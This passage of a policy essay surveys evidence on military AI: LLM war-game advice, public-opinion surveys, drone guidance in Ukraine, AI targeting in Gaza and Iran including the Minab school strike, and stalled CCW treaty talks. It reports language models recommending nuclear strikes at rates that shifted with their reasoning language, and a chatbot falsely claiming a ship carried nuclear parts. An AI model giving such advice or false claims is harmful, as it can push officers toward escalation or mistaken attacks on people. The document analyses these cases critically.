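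The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), by Touchent, gave nine models the same history of nine rounds in a contest over an imaginary resource and asked for the next move. Only one side had nuclear weapons. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An officer who asked such a model for advice would get an answer that depended partly on something irrelevant to the crisis.

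### What changes public support

Surveys reach many more people than war games, and most ask about the public's own preferences. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) is an exception that tests deterrence directly. It presented British members of parliament and members of the public with a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. Respondents found nuclear threats more credible when an automated system would carry them out. Payne calls the implications for crisis stability troubling, because the threat gains its credibility from the loss of human control. However, respondents were told that the system was automated, while a real government would have to convince its rival that it was.

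Simple polls find broad opposition to autonomous weapons. In an Ipsos poll published in 2021 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, about 61 per cent of people across 28 countries opposed their use in war and about 21 per cent supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill. The question did not mention what weapons an enemy might have or what a country might lose by giving up autonomous weapons.

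*Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two survey experiments with Americans. People became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became much more willing to use such weapons when doing so would protect American troops. Public opinion therefore seems to follow the logic of the arming game, in which a state wants to arm if it expects its rival to arm.

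Concern about machine error, by contrast, lowers support for autonomous weapons. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) surveyed a large sample of Americans about three worries: that the weapons make mistakes, that nobody would be responsible for the results, and that killing by machine is undignified. Support depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than weapons with human operators. The survey found limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition.

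Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to stress dignity because better software cannot weaken that argument, but appeals to dignity seem to move Americans less than warnings about mistakes. Many people tell pollsters that machines should not kill, yet their support for autonomous weapons changes with the weapons' accuracy.

Fiction may account for some of the opposition too. Young and Carpenter (2018), in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have changed their minds, or people who already worried about such machines may have chosen to watch them. If the films did have an effect, vivid harm can influence opinion even when it is imaginary. The visible-harm claim depends on how people would react to footage of a real strike on civilians. None of this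 evidence measures that, and reading that a weapon makes mistakes is a weak substitute for seeing such footage.

### Public aversion as a limit on governments

Surveys about nuclear weapons suggest that people's aversion to a weapon weakens when it seems more useful. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans how to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. Nuclear and conventional attacks were expected to kill the same number of civilians. Only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear attack when both were equally likely to succeed, but the share rose to about half when the conventional attack was half as likely to succeed as the nuclear one.

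Sagan and Valentino then focused on civilian deaths in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Respondents could end a hypothetical war with Iran by invading, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city, which would kill 100,000 civilians. About 60 per cent approved of the bomb. Approval barely changed when the number of dead civilians rose to 2 million, so descriptions of enormous harm did little to restrain people who thought their own soldiers would otherwise die.

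American leaders have been more restrained than these respondents, so their restraint cannot rest on public opinion alone. Someone answering a survey by themselves in a few minutes is in a very different position from a cabinet. The teams in the games by Schneider and colleagues argued for hours, and the great majority rejected nuclear use. One player who pushed for it reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive". Surveys may therefore exaggerate how willing a government would be to use a terrible weapon, or how much it would take public opposition to prevent that use.

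Public aversion is likely to matter most for decisions that voters can see and that do little to weaken security. AI Frontiers predicts an outcry if a leader proposed letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and notes that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". A software update that lets a drone choose which tank to attack would attract much less notice, and the government could defend it as a way to save soldiers' lives. Public opposition might still persuade a country that feels safe to give up autonomous weapons, as it helped persuade many countries to give up landmines.

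Public opposition in peacetime has not been enough to get the countries with the largest programmes to negotiate binding rules. Majorities in both the United States and Russia opposed autonomous weapons in the Ipsos poll, but both governments still resist such negotiations.

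## What recent wars show

Real wars can test whether AI-enabled forces deter attack and whether visible harm slows the spread of autonomous weapons, two predictions that games and surveys cannot settle. Military AI has played a large part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Israel's war in Gaza, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In most documented cases, a person still chose or approved the target.

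| War | System | What it does | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Most small attack drones | Fly under a pilot's control, by radio or cable | The pilot |
| Ukraine | Drones with final guidance | Follow a target the pilot has marked | The pilot |
| Ukraine | Drones that search an area | Find and strike an object alone | Software; few confirmed cases |
| Gaza | Lavender | Rates how likely a person is to be a militant | An officer approves the software's suggestion |
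| Iran | Maven Smart System | Combines intelligence and recommends sites to strike | An officer approves the software's suggestion |

Only drones that search for targets on their own are autonomous weapons as defined earlier. Lavender and Maven are decision-support systems, and a drone with only final guidance is much like a homing missile.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. President Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million in 2024. Very few of these drones could guide themselves to a target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that Ukraine's forces bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, roughly 0.5 per cent of the country's production. The share has probably grown since. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there were tens of thousands of drones on the front lines, most of them remotely controlled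 and none really cooperating with each other.

A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. A jammer near the target can drown out the radio signal as the drone approaches, so the drone often misses. With final guidance, a small onboard computer takes over once the pilot has marked the target. Bondar found that this raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If a drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $200 computer that raises the success rate to 75 per cent would cut the cost per hit to about $930. Even an army that doesn't want to remove the pilot would therefore have a strong reason to buy the computer.

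Final guidance works only if the pilot can recognise the target while the radio link still holds. The further a jammer reaches, the earlier the pilot has to mark the target, until the target is only a few pixels on the screen. At that range, the drone has to find the target on its own, which would make it an autonomous weapon. Both armies face this pressure because both use jammers.

Russia and Ukraine have found another way around jamming. Since 2024 they have flown many drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be blocked by radio jammers. The cable can snag or break, and it limits how far the drone can fly. Even so, it is the closest thing yet to the unjammable link that might make a ban on autonomy easier to accept. The popularity of these drones suggests that the armies mainly want weapons that reach their targets, whether or not a human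 pilots them.

Software that searches for targets on its own also still misses many of them. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The article also cites data published in 2024 on the Pentagon's Maven software, which identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. Such errors restrain armies for now, but better software would remove that restraint.

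### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew the software was wrong about one time in ten. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts check every target independently.

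If the officers' account is right, human approval had become almost a formality. But foreign governments that objected to the destruction restricted arms sales to Israel. Spain did so, and Germany did for a few months. These measures concerned Israel's conduct of the war. Israel's own arms exports still reached a record of about $14.8 billion in 2024.

The United States used AI on a larger scale against Iran. Maven, which Palantir developed, now combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data from more than 179 feeds, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose account GZERO Media (2026) summarised. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and about 5,000 afterwards. Manson warned that the work had become so fast that people were losing the ability to cross-check it.

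*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The rate of one target every 86 seconds doesn't alone show that the checks were hasty. If 100 officers were on duty at all times, they could have spent more than two hours on each target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air defence sites.

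A faster system can do more harm even if it makes fewer mistakes per target. If an army strikes five times as many targets, its error rate has to fall by 80 per cent to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same. Early experience with Maven gives little reason to expect such an improvement. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia rose when the military introduced AI there, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. The Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the rise may have had little to do with the software.

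### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while other counts range from about 150 to more than 175. The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by late November. The fullest account of the causes is the one officials gave Bloomberg, which Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*.

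US databases had for years listed the compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017, builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances that separated the school from the base next door. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

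In 2026 military staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff assumed, for reasons that are unclear, that Maven would flag old or contradictory records. The demand for an overwhelming opening attack also left less time to confirm targets. The military's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 per cent over several years, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site before the launch.

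Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added features that look for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. Software can work as designed and still lead people to check less carefully, and Palantir's denial does not rule this out.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who deny that AI caused the strike on the school. *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-generated summary from a monitor run by the OECD, says that Maven's recommendations contributed to it. In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said that AI had helped with the targeting but that a human probably made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He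 Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The strike seems to have happened only because a record was outdated, nobody checked recent images, and people trusted the software too much. Correcting any one of these failures might have saved the school, so anyone who wants to defend the software, the analysts or the commanders can blame another cause. The military has also made similar mistakes without AI. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with the US attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people two years before Project Maven began. But AI may have made this mistake more likely by allowing so many strikes in one day.

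Minab therefore meets only part of the definition of visible harm. The deaths were sudden, and people around the world saw the ruins. Investigators traced the missiles to the United States, though President Trump first blamed Iran and later said that nobody would ever know what happened. A United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. But without Maven's logs and the unpublished report, nobody outside the military can say how much the system contributed. People had also approved the Tomahawk's target location, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered the attack.

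Torpey also mentions that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East after a chatbot used by a US analyst wrongly claimed it was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. The error could have caused a crisis between two nuclear powers, but it harmed nobody and left no destruction to film.

### American policy before and after Minab

The main US decisions on military AI since February 2026 show little sign of greater caution, which we would expect to see if visible harm slowed the technology's spread.

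| Date | Decision | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Hegseth orders small attack drones for every Army squad by the end of fiscal 2026 | More drones |
| January 2026 | The Pentagon requires AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models | Fewer limits |
| **28 February 2026** | **The strike on Minab** | |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump orders a rewrite of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days | Probably faster approval |
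| 10 June 2026 | A Senate committee drafts rules on human judgement and urges wider use | More oversight and more weapons |
| July 2026 | Hegseth puts uncrewed systems under a single manager | Faster buying |
| 30 September 2026 | Hegseth announces an Autonomous Warfare Command | More autonomous weapons |

Directive 3000.09, the policy that Trump wants rewritten, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each target. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what the Pentagon would do if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use judgment. The order also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

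Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The dispute began before the Minab strike, so the strike cannot explain the company's position.

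The Senate committee's draft is the best sign of restraint. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the weapon record how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon collect data on failures and near misses. Investigators would need these records after another strike like the one in Minab. The draft would also forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. But it also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the testing office that would enforce the standards. The draft mostly follows a bill by two Democratic senators, and it came after both the school strike and the quarrel with Anthropic, so it is hard to tell which of the two events influenced it more.

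More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask what part AI played in the strike, and the Pentagon has not answered them publicly. O'Connor notes that Trump and Vice President Vance both accepted that the war had probably contributed to the Republicans' losses in the November elections. But voters had many reasons to dislike the war, including a blocked oil route and no end in sight, so the result is weak evidence of what they think of targeting software.

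The strike has even become an argument for more AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military expects AI to close the gaps between databases that the investigation exposed. Palantir's new features have reportedly already caught some anomalies. They may well prevent some deaths, but they also make the staff more dependent on the system that some of them had trusted too much.

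Nine months is a short time to judge the visible-harm claim. Research on focusing events suggests that policy often changes only after several of them. Democrats also take control of Congress in January 2027. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, expect fear of extreme risks to help bring about limits on military AI, as they believe it did with nuclear and biological weapons. They also note that American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May, though each government still worries that slowing down would give the other an advantage.

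### A race to adopt

In 2025 Hegseth justified the order to arm every squad partly by pointing out that global production of military drones had "skyrocketed" over three years (Breaking Defense, 2025). This is close to the textbook definition of an arms race. Countries are copying each other's military organisations as well as their weapons. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems in 2024, and Russia did so in 2025. The American Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its planners were to have the armed services set up careers in robotics by early December 2026 and choose a commander by 7 January. Under the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary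 laws.

Weapon designs spread quickly too. Iran supplied Russia with the Shahed, a cheap long-range attack drone, and Russia then built a factory to make its own version. In December 2025 the United States announced it had sent a squadron of drones modelled on the Shahed to the Middle East. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered by a person, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but manufacturers can add cameras and target-recognition software. Armed groups in Myanmar and Sudan also use drones now, mostly simple ones that people fly remotely.

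Spending is harder to interpret. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion and calls this the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in US history, after inflation. The total includes about $92 billion above the president's discretionary request, for priorities that include drones and defences against them but also munitions, shipbuilding and nuclear forces. The total is 3.22 per cent of national income, which is still well below the Cold War average. China's official defence budget grew by about 7 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, but China does not publish how much of it goes to autonomy.

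Scharre does not see a spending race in these numbers. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like computers than battleships, and that armed forces compete over how well they adopt it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that working out how to use a technology matters more than getting it first or having the best version, and gave tanks and aeroplanes as examples. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and some of France's were better armoured, but Germany grouped its tanks in fast-moving divisions with radios and won within weeks.

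The new American command fits this view, since its main purpose is to bring scattered drone programmes together and teach the armed forces to use them. But Scharre's estimate that AI took up about 1 per cent of the US military budget dates from 2024, and the command's plan to buy drones in bulk could make it out of date. His denial of an arms race is also less reassuring than it sounds, because states that improve their weapons in response to each other are in an arms race by the definition used here, whatever they spend. Scharre fears an "arms race in speed", in which each side hands more decisions to machines to keep up with the other. A treaty that capped budgets or numbers of drones would not stop this kind of race.

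Such a race would show most clearly in rules on human approval, but only the United States publishes its rules in any detail, and it is now revising them. China and Russia have made general statements about human control without publishing comparable procedures, so outsiders cannot tell whether their commanders need the same approvals as they did five years ago. China displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and undersea drones at a parade in September 2025, which fits the pattern of states showing the size of a force while hiding its software.

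### Attacks that deterrence did not prevent

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel across a border lined with cameras, sensors and remotely operated machine guns. Hamas had studied these defences and used cheap drones to drop explosives on the towers that held the cameras and guns. The guns were not autonomous, but the attack shows that a strong technical defence can fail to deter an attacker who has privately found a weakness in it.

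Iran's drones and missiles did not prevent the United States and Israel from attacking in June 2025 or February 2026, and American superiority in AI did not keep Iran from hitting back. In late November 2026 Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) reports that the United States had achieved none of its stated goals by June 2026. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory.

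The inequality with assurance, (p − e) × C > q × B, helps explain Iran's behaviour. Once the bombing began, Iran could expect it to continue whether or not Iran retaliated. If e, the chance of being attacked anyway, is nearly as high as p, the left side is close to zero, and even a very powerful force deters nothing. Iran's case is weak evidence about deterrence before a war, when a state still has something to lose.

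Ukraine's drones have done better at denial. They have made it very dangerous for Russian vehicles to move within many kilometres of the front, and Russia has largely replaced big armoured attacks with attacks by small groups of soldiers. But Russia has kept attacking, presumably because its leaders value winning very highly. A government that has not yet started a war might be deterred by the prospect of similar losses.

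All these cases come from wars, so they leave out any attack that deterrence prevented. Suppose that half of all serious crises would end in an attack without AI-enabled forces. If such forces prevent nine in ten of those attacks, 5 per cent of crises would still end in one. If they prevent only one in ten, 45 per cent would. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely, and then saw a crisis end in an attack, should be 90 per cent sure that the lower rate is right. If the crisis ended peacefully instead, they should be only 63 per cent sure that the higher rate is right.

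That reasoning holds only if the observer picked the crisis before knowing how it would end. Someone who studies only wars will find an attack in every case, however well deterrence works elsewhere. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran can therefore disprove the claim that advanced forces always deter, but they can't show how often such forces fail to deter.

A fair test would list crises in advance and compare states that had AI-enabled forces with states that did not. But few states have had such forces for long, and those that buy them often expect to be attacked. They might suffer more wars than other states even if the weapons discouraged some attacks, just as people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't.

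Taiwan may become the most closely watched case of deterrence by drones. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with thousands of drones if China invaded. If China never invades, supporters of the plan will credit the drones. But Chinese leaders might have feared sanctions or nuclear war more, or might never have meant to invade, and they would have little reason to reveal the reason.

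## What states have agreed about autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva were discussing limits on autonomous weapons while armies in Ukraine and the Middle East were adopting military AI. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met informally for three years, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts began work in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, none of which bans a weapon. Under these principles, the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for using them.

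Governments disagreed about what should come next. In 2022 the United States and five allies proposed "principles and good practices" (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). In 2023, 14 states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft treaty as a sixth CCW protocol (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). That November the parties gave the group a mandate that both sides could accept, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines.

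The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. They describe autonomous weapons and set out measures for obeying the laws of war. Under these measures, states should limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation, be able to stop a weapon where feasible, and guard against automation bias. The ICRC objected that the group had only restated general principles and not agreed on any prohibition.

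Even a ban on weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict was removed from the draft, although many states supported it. Armies have little use for such weapons, so the history of arms control suggests that this ban should have been one of the easiest to accept. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian representatives had removed a number of safeguards. The two governments may object to new law in general as well as to losing particular weapons. According to the campaign group WILPF, Belgium had complained in March that delegates were deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

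### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the review conference in November, governments put forward rival plans for the next mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed 15 days a year and a draft protocol by 2028. The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report in 2031.

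On the first day, 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, which include the European Union (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The parties never adopted an agenda. They discussed the mandate behind closed doors, and the fullest account of those discussions is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The table is based on his account.

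| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
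| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates heard that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States, but does not name any wording it refused on the last night.

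The final document supports the main point of this account. Its decision does not contain the word "negotiate", according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the adopted version. The document does not record who objected or why.

Løvold is too pessimistic on two points, though. Under the document, the group must set out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice, so the planned instrument has clearer content than Løvold's phrase "no clear content" suggests. The group must also recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The United States had asked for five years and an expressly non-binding text, but it got two years and no decision on whether the text will be binding, so Løvold is wrong to conclude that both Russia and the United States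 got what they wanted. Both countries can still block a protocol in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The group has moved from listing elements to drafting a full text, but after 13 years the parties have not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

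### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners and journalists give several figures for the support behind a treaty, and each measures something different.

| What states did | Number |
|---|---|
| Voted in a UN committee on 29 October 2026 for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163, with 5 against and 9 abstaining |
| Have expressed support for a binding instrument, by the campaign's count | 130 |
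| Supported a binding instrument at the conference, or were open to negotiating one | 98 |
| Declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft elements | Over 70, of which 66 are CCW parties |
| Backed the plan for a protocol within a year | About a dozen |

The largest number is the weakest evidence of support for a treaty, because a government that prefers voluntary guidelines could also vote to negotiate "an instrument". The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist reports that some of these states were only open to negotiating, which the title omits. The 66 parties in a Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026) are just over half of the CCW's 128.

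Support has still grown a great deal since 2020, when only 30 states backed a ban. The 130 states are two-thirds of the UN's members, well above the one-third threshold that Rosert and Sauer mentioned, though a binding instrument might regulate most autonomous weapons instead of banning them. But influential states matter too. The no votes in October came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, and China abstained.

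The United States voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, and has voted against them since 2025. The wording has also become more demanding. The 2025 resolution asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), while the 2026 resolution asked them to move on to negotiations. The change of president probably explains more of the American shift than the change in wording does, but the votes alone cannot prove it.

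### The reasons governments give

A government's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but they do show what it thinks other governments will accept.

In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that a voluntary text would be easier to update as technology changed and would not have to wait for ratification. It also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. These arguments concern law and safety, but when Hegseth ordered more drones for the US Army in 2025, one of the reasons was growing drone production worldwide. Competition with rivals seems to matter more in US decisions about weapons than in the arguments the US makes in Geneva.

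Russia cites military need more openly. It maintains that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and it has argued in the CCW that states must balance humanitarian concerns against their defence interests.

China said in 2018 that it wanted a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that would kill indiscriminately and that nobody could stop once they had started, which few armies want.

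Ukraine is the hardest case for the claim that visible harm brings restraint, since few countries have seen more damage from drones. In early 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, called fully autonomous drones a logical and inevitable next step. In September 2025 President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that the world was in the most destructive arms race in history and needed rules for AI in weapons. These positions are compatible because a country under attack can want limits that apply to everyone and still refuse to be the only side without the weapon.

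In November 2024 Ukraine abstained on a UN resolution that called for extra talks on autonomous weapons. So did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which later left the landmine treaty. Fear of Russia explains this pattern better than how much harm each country had seen.

Supporters of a treaty mostly warn about the future. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said in November that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked states to agree on binding rules "before it is too late". Japan, which prefers non-binding rules, came closest to mentioning distrust of rivals. In 2024 it argued that, in a severe security environment, rules would work only if the countries with the most advanced technology took part.

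Campaigners refer to present harm more often. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that governments were still talking "while these weapons enable atrocities". Reports in August 2026 also described civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) mentions them as part of the background to the seven states' proposal. Three months after those reports, Russia, which was fighting in Ukraine, refused to negotiate.

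Harm may have persuaded other governments to support negotiations. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. A year later, more than 70 did (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The war in Ukraine continued throughout that year, and the school in Minab was hit in February 2026. But the group's mandate was also about to expire and campaigners were collecting declarations of support, so the number would probably have risen anyway.

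### Narrower agreements

Some governments that reject a treaty have accepted weaker commitments. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states agreed to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test the systems, and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding and does not limit how many weapons a state builds or how autonomous they are.

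A first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this from the text that other countries endorsed in November 2023. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Peru that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had jointly made a similar commitment in 2022.

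The short statement by Biden and Xi does not define human control or provide for inspections, and it does not cover AI that analyses warnings of an attack or advises a president. Still, it is a rare case of the United States and China accepting the same limit on military AI. For several reasons, it was easier to agree on than a limit on drones would be.

A state whose nuclear missiles would survive a first strike gains little by letting a machine decide when to launch them, but a drone that can find its target despite jamming is useful every day of a war. A rule on nuclear launch also involves fewer countries, since only nine have nuclear weapons and dozens have armed drones. And because it concerns one extremely rare decision, it is much clearer than a rule covering thousands of strikes a day.

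Cheating would also bring less advantage. In the arming game, each state gets 3 if both hold back, and a state that arms alone gets 4. A state that automated nuclear launch alone might start a war by accident and gain almost nothing, so its payoff might be only 2. It would then keep people in control as long as its rival did, even if nobody could inspect its command system. But if a state feared that a first strike would destroy its leaders before they could order retaliation, its payoff from automating alone might rise above 3. That is why Horowitz expects states with insecure arsenals to be more tempted by automation.

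Horowitz and Scharre proposed another limited step in 2021, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Their model was the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their warships would keep a safe distance, avoid simulated attacks on each other and signal their intentions. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. A modern version might set how close an uncrewed ship may come to a foreign warship, what signals it must give, and whom to call if it behaves strangely.

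Such rules are easier to verify than limits on software, because the other side can see a ship's movements. They would also reduce e, the chance that a state suffers an attack despite holding back. The agreement would help most in peacetime and early in a crisis, when both sides want to avoid a fight. It would not have prevented the strike on Minab, because the attacker intended it.

### Talks outside the CCW

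Supporters of a treaty can keep pursuing one in the CCW until 2028. The expert group will meet for ten days in 2027, split between March and August–September, and for ten more in 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Belgium warned before the conference that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Løvold now thinks serious supporters must go elsewhere.

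States could start separate talks, as the campaign against landmines did, or use the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Arms treaties pursued through the assembly have had mixed results. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms exports. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia did not join. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons after talks set up by the General Assembly. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and some of them, China most of all, have enlarged their arsenals since.

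The main objection to leaving the CCW is that a treaty without the largest producers would restrain only states that pose little threat. North Korea and Russia voted against negotiations in October, and China abstained. 日本時事新聞 argues that a treaty without these three countries would bind Japan but not them. In the arming game, Japan would then face the worst outcome, in which it does not arm and its rivals do.

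But staying in the CCW does not solve this problem, because its protocols bind only the states that join them. The ban on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, more than 30 years after its adoption. The United States and Russia could have let others negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons and then refused to join it. Their resistance suggests that they expect a treaty to disadvantage them even if they don't join it. For example, allies that had joined might refuse to host American autonomous weapons, and companies in those countries might stop supplying parts. Or the United States and Russia may have resisted simply because the consensus rule made it easy.

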